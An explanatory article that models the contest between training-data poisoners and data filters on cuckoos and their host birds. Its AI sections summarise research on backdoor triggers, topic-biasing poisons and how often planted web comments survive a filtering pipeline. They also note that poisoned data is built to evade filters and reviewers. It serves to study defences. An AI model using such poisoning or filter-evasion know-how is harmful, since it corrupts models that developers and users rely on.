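# Data poisoning and data filtering as an arms race, modelled on cuckoos and their hosts

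## How a cuckoo's egg resembles a poisoned document

In brood parasitism, an animal leaves its young for another to raise. The best-known example is the common cuckoo, which lays its eggs in the nests of much smaller birds. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data an AI model learns from. In both cases, an intruder slips a bad item in among good ones, and the defender must decide what to throw out without a reliable way to tell them apart. Biologists have studied for decades when a bird does better to eject a suspect egg than to leave it, and how cuckoos' eggs change in response to such inspection. The people who assemble text for language models, the systems behind chatbots, face a similar choice on a far larger scale.

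### The cuckoo and the reed warbler

About 1% of bird species breed only by parasitising other species, according to Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014), in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*. The habit evolved seven separate times, among cuckoos, cowbirds, finches, honeyguides and ducks. The parasite lays the egg, and the host raises the chick.

Reed warblers, small birds that nest in reedbeds, are regular hosts of the common cuckoo in Britain, and their clutches average four eggs. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, describes how the cuckoo parasitises them. The female cuckoo arrives in the late afternoon while the warblers are still laying, takes one of their eggs, lays one of her own in its place and leaves, all in less than ten seconds. Her egg needs a day less incubation than theirs, so it hatches first. A few hours later the chick,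 still naked and blind, pushes every other egg and chick out of the nest. The warblers feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, and they raise none of their own young from that clutch.

Saying that a cuckoo removes exactly one egg is a slight simplification. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Why cuckoos remove host eggs*, note that cuckoos usually take one or two. They filmed cuckoos at nests of a related host, the Oriental reed warbler, in northern China. Cuckoos that had an egg or a stick to bite on laid in about 5.1 seconds, against 8.1 seconds in an empty nest, so Wang and colleagues treat egg removal as a by-product of biting down to lay faster.

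Feeney and colleagues describe several ways that hosts get rid of a foreign egg. Some hosts grasp it in the bill or puncture it and throw it out, some bury it in the nest lining or build a new nest on top, and some abandon the nest. The bird must first identify the foreign egg, which it can do by comparing each egg with what it has learned its own eggs look like or by looking for the odd one in the clutch. In experiments on two host species, both mechanisms contributed to recognition.

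Cuckoos get their eggs past hosts by mimicry. Biologists distinguish at least fifteen types of common cuckoo egg in Europe, and each female lays one type, which matches the eggs of her favoured host more or less closely. Davies links this resemblance to inspection by hosts. Most European hosts reject eggs unlike their own, and the cuckoos that use them lay a reasonable match. Dunnocks accept any egg, and the cuckoos that use them lay a pale brown, densely spotted egg beside the dunnock's plain turquoise ones. Cuckoos have also influenced how hosts behave, since birds that cuckoos cannot exploit, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, seldom reject odd eggs. Each side has evolved in response to the other, which biologists call a coevolutionary arms race.

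A rival explanation for the resemblance is that it protects the egg from other cuckoos, since a second cuckoo visiting the same nest would gain by removing the first one's egg. In reed warblers, this pressure seems much weaker than rejection by the hosts. On Davies's study site, second cuckoos visited 14% of parasitised nests, while the warblers rejected badly matched eggs at 69% of nests.

### How web pages become training data

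Most of a language model's training text comes from the public web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers keep very little of what they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, reports that its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 9.7 billion left, under 4%, after removing spam, highly repetitive pages and duplicates.

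A typical pipeline first extracts the readable text from each page and discards menus and other boilerplate. Simple rules then drop documents that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that come from blocklisted addresses. A language detector keeps documents in the wanted language, and a trained classifier scores the remaining documents for quality. Data filtering here means any such screening before training, and the filter operator is the person or company that runs it.

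Most of this machinery exists to remove rubbish, and it was unclear how it would treat text planted on purpose. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They replaced reader comments on archived pages with planted text and ran the altered pages through the tools behind Olmo 3's data. They posted nothing on live websites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% carried comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages where they survived then passed all the filters. Multiplying the three (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about a 0.13% chance that text aimed at a randomly chosen page reaches the training data.

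The filters removed 94.5% of the altered pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages with their original comments. Nobody designed the pipeline to distinguish planted comments from natural ones, and it barely does. Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, and another developer's could behave differently.

### What a poisoner can achieve

In *What is AI poisoning?*, Mirjalili (2025) compares poisoning to slipping a few rigged flashcards into a student's study pile. A poisoned document is a training example that someone, the poisoner, plants to change what the model learns. Every other example counts as clean, even if it is badly written.

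The crudest kind of poisoning attack aims to make the whole model worse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this availability poisoning. It dates the first known poisoning attack of any kind to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Another early attack corrupted the training of a spam filter so that it began to flag legitimate mail. Damage of this kind tends to show up in ordinary performance measurements, so it is less useful to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

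A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models that wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish. Standard evaluations can miss a backdoor because the evaluators do not know the trigger.

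The third aim is to bias a model's answers on one subject without using a trigger. Mirjalili gives the example of a poisoner who fills free web pages with the claim that eating lettuce cures cancer, hoping that a model will repeat it. Graf and colleagues tested a milder version with pairs of rival companies. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) favoured the poisoner's choice in 71.5% of test comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Further training on chat and safety examples reduced the figure to 54.0%, so the finished product may not keep the full effect of a successful poisoning.

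*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences into those that remove suspicious samples before training, those that reduce their effect during training, and those that examine or repair the model afterwards. Removing samples before training corresponds to a host throwing out an egg. It relies on the assumption, stated by NIST, that poisoned samples typically look different from regular ones. A careful poisoner tries to remove that difference. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) says that poisoned data should blend in with normal data well enough to get past both automated checks and human reviewers. This is mimicry in the biological sense, a resemblance that exists because somebody is inspecting, although a person designs it here and natural selection produced it in the cuckoo.

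### Two errors and a base rate

A host bird or data filter that cannot perfectly tell good from bad will make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection is throwing out the bird's own egg or a clean document, and a false acceptance is keeping a parasite's egg or a poisoned document. Being stricter reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* explains that the eggs within one clutch vary, so a warbler with too strict a rule loses some of its own, while one with too lax a rule risks accepting any cuckoo egg.

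How often each mistake occurs depends on the inspector's skill and on the base rate, which is the share of nests parasitised or documents poisoned before any inspection. The base rate can be high among birds. Davies reports that cuckoos parasitised 22% of reed warbler nests on fenland study sites in 1985, 9% in 1986, and 6% across Britain. At one of the Chinese wetlands where Wang and colleagues worked, the rate for Oriental reed warblers has ranged from 34% to 66% over the years.

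Suppose an inspector flags 90% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of good ones (both figures are invented for this example). If it checks 1,000 nests at the 1985 rate of 22%, it flags 198 of the 220 parasitised nests, misses the other 22, and wrongly flags 39 of the 780 unparasitised nests. About five in six alarms are correct. At the British average of 6%, it raises 54 correct alarms and 47 false ones, so only slightly more than half are correct.

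In the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of a model with 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words). If all the others were the same length, the training set would hold roughly 155 million documents. The same inspector would catch 225 of the 250 poisoned documents and miss 25. It would also discard about 7.7 million clean documents, or some 34,000 for every poisoned one it removed.

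The inspector is as skilled in the last case as in the first, but bad items are more than a hundred thousand times rarer, so nearly everything it throws out is good. Whether it is still worth discarding good documents to remove bad ones depends on how valuable a clean document is and how much harm the missed bad ones do, just as a warbler's best response depends on how many young it loses when it rejects an egg by mistake.

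### The correspondence, and who has used it

The parts of the two contests line up as follows.

| In the reedbed | In the training data |
|---|---|
| Nest | Dataset |
| Egg | Document |
| Cuckoo (parasite) | Poisoner |
| Warbler (host) | Filter operator |
| Ejecting an egg | Filtering out a document |
| Egg mimicry | Poisoned text disguised as ordinary text |
| Parasitism rate | Poisoning rate |

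The comparison is imperfect, most obviously because one accepted cuckoo egg is enough to destroy a brood, while an attack on a model needs multiple poisoned documents to get past the filter.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit a model of brood parasitism to the poisoning of training data. Researchers on poisoning have drawn other comparisons. Graf and colleagues, for example, compare it to propaganda campaigns and networks of fake social media accounts, with web crawlers as the audience instead of human readers.

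Cuckoo search, a well-known method in computer science, is named after the bird but has nothing to do with poisoning. Yang and Deb (2009) introduced it in *Cuckoo Search via Lévy Flights* as a procedure for finding good solutions to mathematical problems. Each egg in a nest represents a candidate solution, and a new cuckoo's egg replaces an existing egg picked at random if it scores better. In every round, the procedure also abandons a fixed fraction of the worst nests (a quarter, in most of their runs) and fills them with new candidates. The cuckoo's egg here is a possible improvement, which the user wants to keep. Nothing in the procedure corresponds to a forgery or to the harm a host suffers when it throws out the wrong egg.

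The bird models therefore provide no parameter values for training data. To use one, a filter operator would have to estimate the base rate of poisoned documents and the filter's two error rates. The base rate is harder to estimate because well-disguised poisoned documents are difficult to find and count.

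## When rejecting an egg costs more than accepting it

On the fenland sites that Davies studied, reed warblers accepted 81% of real cuckoo eggs, although accepting one normally means losing the whole brood. In 1996, Davies, Michael Brooke and Alex Kacelnik published a calculation showing that accepting can be the better choice. A warbler that tries to throw out a well-matched cuckoo egg sometimes throws out its own instead, and if cuckoos are rare enough, these mistakes harm the warblers more than the cuckoos do.

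### The reed warbler's payoffs

The calculation measures success by the number of eggs that could still produce young. It compares a bird that always accepts with one that tries to reject, first in a nest without a cuckoo egg (a clean nest) and then in a parasitised one.

The accepting bird keeps its full clutch of four in a clean nest and ends up with nothing in a parasitised one.

A rejecting bird in a parasitised nest starts with three eggs of its own, since the cuckoo took one. In 30% of rejections it removes the wrong egg, so the cuckoo's egg stays and the payoff is again zero. In the other 70% it removes the cuckoo's egg but cracks an average of 0.5 of its own, which leaves 2.5. Its average payoff is therefore 0.7 × 2.5, or 1.75.

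In a nest without a cuckoo egg, a rejecting bird can only harm its own clutch. Davies assumes that it makes a mistake in the same 30% of cases. Based on observations, each mistake loses 1.2 of the 4 eggs and leaves 2.8, so the average is (0.7 × 4) + (0.3 × 2.8) = 3.64 eggs, which Davies rounds to 3.6.

| | Clean nest | Parasitised nest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0 |
| Reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

A warbler that knew which kind of nest it had would accept in the clean one and reject in the parasitised one. A warbler that doesn't know has to go by the average over both. Write p for the share of nests that are parasitised, C for what rejecting loses in a clean nest (4 − 3.6 = 0.4) and B for what it gains in a parasitised one (1.75 − 0 = 1.75). Rejecting pays when the expected gain, pB, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)C. The two are equal at the critical rate:

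p* = C / (C + B)

For the reed warbler, the critical rate is 0.4/2.15, or about 19%, the figure Davies gives. That figure uses a rounded payoff; with the unrounded 3.64, C is 0.36 and the critical rate falls to 17%.

The same formula applies to any choice between two actions under two possible conditions. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Web Topics*, a set of companion pages to a textbook, uses it for a thirsty monkey deciding whether to climb down for a drink when a jaguar may be waiting. Staying in the tree is worth 15 if there is a jaguar and 25 if not, while climbing down is worth 3 if there is a jaguar and 35 if not. Staying therefore gains 12 if there is a jaguar and loses 10 if not, so the monkey should stay when the chance of a jaguar exceeds 10/22, or about 45%. Doubling all four payoffs would not change this threshold, because only the ratio of the differences between them matters.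 Likewise, a bad summer that halved every egg's chance of producing a fledgling would not change the warblers' critical rate.

The 1996 paper also gives an upper figure of 41%. The 19% figure assumes that a rejecting warbler leaves a clean nest alone 70% of the time. If it instead always throws something out, it loses 1.2 of its own eggs in every clean nest. C is then 1.2, B is still 1.75, and the critical rate is 1.2/2.95, or 41%. This is probably the assumption behind the upper figure, since it gives the right number from the same field data.

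The parasitism rate at a single site can cross the critical rate. *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that parasitism at Wicken Fen in Cambridgeshire fell from 24% of nests in 1985 to 1% in 2012. On the payoffs above, with the unrounded 3.64, a bird that always tried to reject would have averaged about 0.15 more eggs per nest than an accepting bird in 1985 and about 0.34 fewer in 2012.

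### Recognition errors and cracked eggs

The warbler loses eggs to both kinds of damage, but the two affect the critical rate very differently. Warblers crack eggs while ejecting a cuckoo's egg, so this loss occurs only in parasitised nests, where saving 2.5 eggs is still far better than saving none. If warblers never cracked an egg, B would rise to 2.1 and the critical rate would fall only from 17% to 15%.

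Recognition errors matter much more because they also happen in clean nests, which are usually the majority. A bird that never made a recognition error would have a C of zero and would benefit from rejecting at any rate of parasitism. The critical rate of parasitism is 5% if the error rate is 10% in both kinds of nest, and 32% if the error rate is 50%.

Cracking is still common. Thorogood and Davies counted 39 ejections of model cuckoo eggs at Wicken Fen over three periods between 1985 and 2012, and in 18 of them the warblers also damaged or removed at least one of their own eggs. The models were made of resin, which a warbler cannot puncture, so the proportion may differ for real eggs.

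The least reliable number in the calculation is probably the error rate in clean nests. The 30% comes from nests with a mimetic egg in them, and Davies applied it to nests without one. Stokke, Røskaft and colleagues, in *Disappearance of eggs from non-parasitized nests of brood parasite hosts*, estimated the losses in clean nests. They checked nests daily in eight populations of seven European species and counted each missing egg as one the host had rejected by mistake. This should overstate the errors, because predators and visiting cuckoos also take eggs, and birds knock some out by accident. But they left out nests that lost several eggs, because predators were the likely cause, and this could hide cases where a host rejected several of its own eggs.

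In five of the seven species, eggs disappeared from fewer than 1% of nests, and the critical rate was between 0 and 1.2%. Almost any amount of parasitism would make rejection worthwhile for these birds. Stokke and colleagues conclude that recognition errors probably matter little for most hosts.

Reed warblers and great reed warblers lost eggs from 7–7.4% of nests. For reed warblers in Spain, the critical rate could be anywhere from 2.9% to 23.3%, depending on how many of the birds were rejectors. The fewer rejectors there were, the more mistakes each must have made to account for the missing eggs, and the higher the critical rate. The top of this range is a little above Davies's 19%, so the two studies differ less in their estimates of how many eggs go missing than in their estimates of how many warblers in unparasitised nests are trying to reject anything. Cuckoos parasitised only 2.0%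 of nests in the Spanish population, so accepting was the better choice there on any of these estimates.

Data from other species are sparse. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* records possible recognition errors at two of 70 control blackbird nests (2.9%) and three of 43 control song thrush nests (6.9%).

*Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* takes the rate of parasitism as given and solves for the error rate at which accepting and rejecting do equally well. In this model, a warbler gets rid of a cuckoo's egg only 19% of the time and cracks an average of 0.3 of its own eggs when it does. It loses one egg when it makes a mistake in a nest without a cuckoo's egg. At 1% parasitism the break-even error rate is 0.52%, so a bird that made a mistake in more than about one in 190 of these unparasitised nests would do better to accept. The break-even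 rate rises to 3.3% at 6% parasitism, the British average, and to 14% at the 22% parasitism that Davies recorded in 1985.

Davies's 70% success rate covers only birds that rejected something, whereas the 19% is the share of all real cuckoo eggs that warblers at Wicken Fen rejected, so it includes birds that never tried. Using the 19% lowers the gain from rejecting from 1.75 eggs per parasitised nest to about 0.5. That comparison is fair only if the error rate is also averaged over all the birds, including those that leave every egg alone.

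The critical rate also depends on how much harm an accepted egg does. Chicks of the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite, do not push out the host's young, and some hosts raise a few of their own beside them. Stokke and colleagues allow for this in their formula, which assumes that a rejecting bird always removes the parasite's egg and never cracks its own:

p* = E / [(F − 1)(1 − c)]

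Here F is the clutch size, E is the number of eggs that a rejecting bird loses from its own clutch through recognition errors, and c is the share of the host's young that survive alongside the parasite's chick. With a clutch of four and the reed warbler's loss of 0.36 eggs, the critical rate for a cuckoo is 12%, because c is zero. If half the host's young survived, the rate would be 24%. If nine in ten survived, it would be 120%, so the host should accept even if every nest were parasitised.

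### Choosing how strict to be

These calculations treat the bird's error rates as fixed, but a bird can change them by being more or less tolerant. Signal detection theory deals with this choice. According to Scharf (2020), it began as a way of telling useful information from random patterns in noisy communication systems, and biologists have applied it to behaviour for more than 50 years. Lynn (2005), for example, applies it to predators that cannot be sure whether their prey is a species worth avoiding or a mimic of one.

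In 1989 the biologist Hudson Kern Reeve used the theory to predict how animals should recognise members of their own species. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020) explain how biologists have since applied his model to eggs in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*. The bird compares each egg with a template, its internal picture of its own eggs. It accepts the egg if the difference is below an acceptance threshold and rejects it otherwise.

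The host's own eggs vary too, so a plot of how far eggs differ from the template has two overlapping humps, one for the host's eggs and one, at larger differences, for the parasite's. The bird is stricter when its threshold is nearer the host's hump.

Discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At a d′ of 3 the humps barely overlap, while at a d′ of 1 they overlap heavily. Mimicry lowers d′ by bringing the peaks together. A host can raise it by laying more uniform eggs, which narrows the humps. Ruiz-Raya and Soler cite studies in which reed warblers and great reed warblers rejected odd eggs more often from more uniform clutches, although other studies found that uniformity mattered less than expected.

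The best threshold depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the parasite's eggs than the host's look a given amount different from the template. Oxford University Press derive the rule for a female bird that judges males by the speed of their song, and it carries over directly to eggs. The bird should reject when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false rejection / gain from a correct rejection) ÷ (p / (1 − p))

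The last term, p/(1 − p), is the prior odds of parasitism, meaning the odds before the bird has looked at the egg.

A false rejection loses the reed warbler 1.2 eggs and a correct one saves 2.5, so the cost ratio is 0.48. At 6% parasitism the prior odds are 0.06/0.94, or about 0.064. Dividing the cost ratio by the prior odds gives a threshold of 7.5. Under this rule, the warbler should throw an egg out only if its appearance is at least 7.5 times as typical of a cuckoo's egg as of its own. The threshold is 1.7 at 22% parasitism and 47.5 at 1%.

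In all three cases, an egg exactly at the threshold has a 32% chance of being a cuckoo's, given its appearance. This figure comes from the critical-rate formula, with 1.2 for C and 2.5 for B (1.2/3.7). The probability that justifies rejection is the same at every base rate, but when cuckoo eggs are rarer, an egg must look stranger to reach it.

### How the threshold moves

To turn the rule into an actual threshold, suppose that the bird gives each nest a single score for how foreign its oddest egg looks. Clean nests score 0 on average, parasitised nests score d′, and both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at a score of x is then e^(d′x − d′²/2), and the best threshold is

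t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[0.48 × (1 − p)/p]

This leaves out the case where a bird correctly suspects that its nest contains a foreign egg but throws out the wrong one. The table gives the best threshold for three levels of mimicry and three rates of parasitism, along with the errors each threshold produces.

| d′ | Parasitism rate | Best threshold | Clean nests wrongly rejected | Cuckoo eggs caught |
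|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (poor mimicry) | 22% | 1.68 | 4.7% | 91% |
| 3 | 6% | 2.17 | 1.5% | 80% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.79 | 0.3% | 58% |
| 2 | 22% | 1.27 | 10.3% | 77% |
| 2 | 6% | 2.01 | 2.2% | 50% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.93 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 1 (good mimicry) | 22% | 1.03 | 15.1% | 49% |
| 1 | 6% | 2.52 | 0.6% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 1% | 4.36 | under 0.01% | 0.04% |

As parasitism becomes rarer, the bird should become more tolerant at every level of mimicry. If cuckoo eggs match its own poorly, it can do this and still catch more than half of them at a parasitism rate of 1%. If they match well, it should almost stop looking for them, since at that rate it would catch about one in 2,600.

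Better mimicry makes cuckoo eggs harder to detect, and it can also make the host do better by accepting more eggs. At 6% parasitism, reducing d′ from 3 to 1 cuts the share of cuckoo eggs caught from 80% to 6.5%. If the bird kept its old threshold of 2.17, it would catch 12%, because the eggs are harder to tell apart. The rest of the drop happens because the bird now does better to raise its threshold to 2.52 and reject fewer eggs. Reducing d′ only to 2, however, lowers the best threshold slightly, from 2.17 to 2.01, so moderately good mimicry should make the bird a little stricter.

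The bottom three rows are probably closest to the reed warbler's situation with a mimetic egg. Error rates of 30% in both kinds of nest, as in Davies's calculation, correspond to a d′ of about 1.05. A bird with that d′ that could set its threshold freely would never do worse on average than one that accepts everything, because it could relax the threshold until it rejected almost nothing. The 19% critical rate applies to a bird that cannot adjust its threshold. But adjusting the threshold helps little when mimicry is good. At 6% parasitism and a d′ of 1, the best threshold saves about 3 more eggs per thousand nests than accepting everything. At a d′ of 3, it saves about 103 more.

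All this assumes that the bird behaves as if it knew the base rate and what both kinds of egg look like. Rodriguez-Girones and Lotem (1999), in *How to detect a cuckoo egg*, similarly assume that the host's behaviour is already adapted to the eggs it meets, in a model that also includes learning. A bird can at least pick up clues about its current risk. *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event* reports that grey bushchats, an Asian host, mostly accepted a blue model egg unless they had previously found a more obviously foreign one in the nest.

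### Hosts that reject in only one direction

Most studies of egg rejection assume that hosts respond to how different an egg looks from their own, whichever way it differs. Eggshell colours run mainly along a single scale from blue-green to brown, so such a host would need two rejection thresholds, one for eggs much bluer than its own and one for eggs much browner.

Some hosts do not do this. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe experiments in which several species of thrush in Europe and North America received model eggs from along this natural colour scale. The thrushes rejected eggs browner than their own but tended to accept bluer ones, even when the difference was just as large. Researchers have since found single-threshold rejection of this kind in great reed warblers, common redstarts and the chalk-browed mockingbird, a South American host of the shiny cowbird. Spots on the egg also affect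 the mockingbird's decision.

The size of the difference alone does not predict whether these birds will keep an egg. The likelihood-ratio rule can still hold, because it depends on how likely an egg is to be a parasite's. If a host's usual parasites lay browner eggs than it does, an unusually blue egg is more likely to be the host's own, and the host is right to keep it. It is still unclear whether this explains the thrushes' behaviour. Ruiz-Raya and Soler mention that the birds might sort colours into categories rather than measure the difference.

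Single-threshold rejection also changes what a parasite needs to imitate. In the classic theory that Hanley (2021) describes, hosts drive the evolution of mimicry by rejecting eggs. But a host that rejects only eggs browner than its own puts no such pressure on a parasite whose eggs are too blue, so that parasite can succeed with a poor match.

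## Models of hosts and parasites evolving together

The critical rate takes the amount of parasitism as given. But over many generations hosts partly determine that amount, because every cuckoo egg they throw out means one fewer cuckoo. The surviving cuckoos come mostly from eggs that hosts failed to spot, so the eggs evolve too. A payoff table cannot show the long-term result, so biologists have built models in which hosts and parasites both evolve.

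### Lag or equilibrium

Some hosts accept almost every foreign egg even though cuckoos or cowbirds regularly lay in their nests. The evolutionary lag explanation is that these hosts would do better to reject foreign eggs but haven't evolved the ability yet. The equilibrium explanation is that accepting is already their best available policy, because rejection would do them more harm than good.

*The role of theoretical models explaining the relationships between brood parasites* (Takasu, 1999) describes how the disagreement arose. In 1975 Rothstein reported that hosts of the brown-headed cowbird fall into two groups, one that almost always accepts odd eggs and one that almost always rejects them. He proposed that the accepters lack a gene for rejection, which would spread through the whole population if it appeared. In 1989 Davies and Brooke found that the common cuckoo's hosts are more varied,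 with rejection rates from 0% to 100%. They interpreted this as a snapshot of species at different stages of building up a defence. In the 1990s Lotem and colleagues argued instead for an equilibrium.

If hosts are lagging behind parasites, rejection should become more common even where parasitism stays the same, whereas at equilibrium it should change only when parasitism or the harm hosts suffer from rejecting changes.

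### How rejection limits itself

Takasu, Kawasaki and colleagues (1993) expressed the equilibrium idea in equations in *A Mathematical Model of the Evolution of Host Defensive Behavior*. Their model follows one cuckoo population and one host population from year to year, counting only females. A single gene with two versions, R and A, determines whether a host rejects cuckoo eggs. A bird with at least one R is a rejecter, and a bird with two copies of A is an accepter. A pair rejects cuckoo eggs if either partner is a rejecter. If z is the share of accepters, a randomly formed pair consists of two accepters with probability z².

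Next year's number of cuckoos is

P(next) = uP + Γ(1 − e^(−aP))z²H

Here P is the number of cuckoos, H is the number of hosts and u is the share of adult cuckoos that survive the year. The term 1 − e^(−aP) is the share of nests in which cuckoos lay. It rises with P and with a, the cuckoos' skill at finding nests. Only eggs in accepters' nests produce young, and Γ is the chance that such an egg becomes an adult cuckoo.

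Next year's number of hosts is

H(next) = H × [v + εf(1 − z²) + f e^(−aP)z²] / (1 + H/k)

Here v is the survival of adult hosts. An accepter pair raises f female chicks if cuckoos miss its nest and none if they find it. A rejecter pair raises εf in either case, where ε < 1 is the share of a normal brood it keeps. Dividing by 1 + H/k represents competition for food or territories.

The share of accepters changes according to which pairs leave more young:

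z(next) = [vz + εf(y²/4 + yz) + f e^(−aP)z²] / [v + εf(1 − z²) + f e^(−aP)z²]

Here y is the share of birds with one copy of each version. Some of their chicks inherit two copies of A, so rejecter pairs also produce accepters.

Accepter and rejecter pairs do equally well when e^(−aP) = ε, so that cuckoos lay in a share 1 − ε of the nests. The critical-rate formula gives the same answer. Compared with an accepter pair, a rejecter pair loses f − εf chicks in a clean nest and gains εf in a parasitised one, so p* = (f − εf)/f = 1 − ε.

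When parasitism is above the critical rate, rejecters raise more young and become more common. That leaves fewer nests where a cuckoo chick can survive, so the number of cuckoos falls. Once parasitism drops below that rate, accepters do better, and their spread gives the cuckoos more places to breed. Takasu and colleagues found that when hosts are plentiful enough, the system always converges on a balance in which parasitism stays at the critical rate and rejecters and accepters coexist.

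For a numerical run, they set ε to 0.95 provisionally, since few data existed. Solving their equations with the values from that run gives these balance points:

| | No rejecter gene | With rejecter gene |
|---|---|---|
| Nests in which cuckoos lay | 19% | 5% |
| Density of female cuckoos | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Density of female hosts | 5.3 | 13.2 |
| Pairs that reject | 0% | 63% |

The host density is 16 before the cuckoos arrive, and they cut it to a third of that if no hosts reject eggs. Once some hosts do, the density recovers most of the way, although 37% of pairs still accept every egg. Their neighbours' rejection keeps cuckoos rare enough for accepting to be safe on average.

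The share of rejecters depends on how many nests a female cuckoo can lay in each season when cuckoos are scarce and hosts are at their full numbers. With the values above, the cuckoos die out if this number is below 3.3. Between 3.3 and 4.1 they persist, but parasitism stays under the critical rate and rejection never spreads. Above 4.1 rejecters spread, and the share of accepter pairs at equilibrium is 4.1 divided by the number of nests. The run used 11.2 nests, which gives the 37%. More abundant hosts therefore have a larger share of rejecters, but cuckoos still lay in 5% of nests.

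A host can therefore go on accepting cuckoo eggs indefinitely, and Takasu and colleagues point out that a host's lack of defences doesn't show that cuckoos have only recently begun to use it. If rejecters lost 20% of their brood instead of 5%, the critical rate would be 20%, just above the 19% that cuckoos reach when no hosts reject their eggs, and the same host would never evolve rejection.

In this model, cuckoos can live alongside rejecters only because rejection reduces a host's fitness. Otherwise, rejecters would spread until the cuckoos died out.

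The model overestimates the benefit of rejection. In it, a rejecter pair always removes the cuckoo's egg and loses the same share of its brood whether or not a cuckoo has visited. With Davies's figure for unparasitised nests, ε would be 0.91 and the critical rate 9%. The full payoffs, which include failed ejections and cracked eggs, give a critical rate of 17%.

The model also assumes that the population is closed and that each bird either accepts or rejects cuckoo eggs for life. Takasu notes that accepters may keep arriving from areas without cuckoos, which could make the dynamics much more complicated. Takasu expects the mixture of accepters and rejecters to survive even if birds can adjust their behaviour, provided they still reject only when doing so benefits them.

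Letting the number of cuckoos change also makes evolution look faster. A rejecter gene took several thousand years to spread in Davies and Brooke's calculation, which held parasitism constant, but it takes less than several hundred in the 1993 model. Takasu concludes that most cuckoos and their hosts are probably near equilibrium unless their numbers are observably changing. The 1993 estimate depends on the values chosen for the model, and it starts when the gene appears, so it leaves out any wait for the right mutation, which is the delay Rothstein had in mind.

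The feedback in this model also depends on cuckoos reproducing only through hosts that accept their eggs. Poisoners don't reproduce through the documents that get past a filter, so filtering reduces their number only if failure discourages them. The effect of filtering on the base rate is therefore a question for game theory.

### When better mimicry ends rejection

Takasu (1998), in *Modelling the arms race in avian brood parasitism*, adds mimicry and finds four possible outcomes, depending on how abundant the host is and how well the parasite's eggs match:

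- Hosts are too scarce to support the parasite, and it dies out.
- Both species persist, and no host rejects, because the cost of rejection is too high for the amount of parasitism.
- Both persist, with rejecters and accepters mixed.
- Both persist, and every host rejects.

Without mimicry, the last outcome is impossible when the parasite has only one host. If every host rejected every parasitic egg, the parasite would die out and rejecters would lose their advantage. With mimicry, rejecters miss some parasitic eggs, so the parasite can survive in a population where every host tries to reject them.

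A small addition to the 1993 model shows how mimicry can move a host between these outcomes. Let m be the share of cuckoo eggs that a rejecter fails to recognise. A rejecter pair then raises no young from that share of its parasitised nests, and the critical rate becomes

p* = (1 − ε) / [(1 − ε) + ε(1 − m)]

With all the other values as before, the balance points are:

| Cuckoo eggs that fool a rejecter | Critical rate | Nests in which cuckoos lay | Hosts |
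|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% | Mixed |
| 30% | 7% | 7% | Mixed |
| 60% | 12% | 14% | All reject |
| 80% | 21% | 19% | All accept |

Moderate mimicry makes rejection more widespread, because cuckoos become common enough that rejection still benefits hosts even when every host rejects. At 80% mimicry, however, a rejecter still suffers all the harm that rejecting causes but saves only one parasitised brood in five. Rejection would then benefit hosts only if cuckoos laid in more than 21% of nests, but this host population can support only enough cuckoos to parasitise 19%, even when every host accepts.

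Takasu's own analysis has the same turning point. Mimicry keeps improving as long as hosts reject cuckoo eggs, but once it passes a certain level, hosts give up their defence if it has any drawback. Hosts that accept nearly perfect cuckoo eggs may therefore be at the end of an arms race. A survey of rejection rates would group them with hosts that accept obvious mismatches and may never have entered one.

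### Parasites with many hosts

Each female common cuckoo favours one host species, so a single-host model is a reasonable approximation. Brown-headed cowbirds, however, lay in the nests of many species. *Why Do All Host Species Not Show Defense Against Avian Brood Parasitism* (Takasu, 1998) extends the model to a parasite that, like the cowbird, uses several hosts without preferring any.

Every host species has its own threshold, the density of parasites above which its rejecters do better than its accepters. A species that loses little by rejecting has a low threshold. All the hosts face the same parasite density, which can match only one threshold at a time. Suppose that three hosts have thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 cowbirds per square kilometre (invented figures) and that the cowbirds settle at 10. The first host then consists entirely of rejecters and the third entirely of accepters, while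 only the second stays mixed. Takasu finds that, with any number of host species, all but one end up with complete defence or none.

In a model with more than one host species, one of them can consist entirely of rejecters even if the parasite has no mimicry. Cowbirds raised by accepting species keep laying in the rejecters' nests, so the rejecters always need their defence. In the model with one host species, by contrast, the spread of rejecters removes the parasitism that favours rejection.

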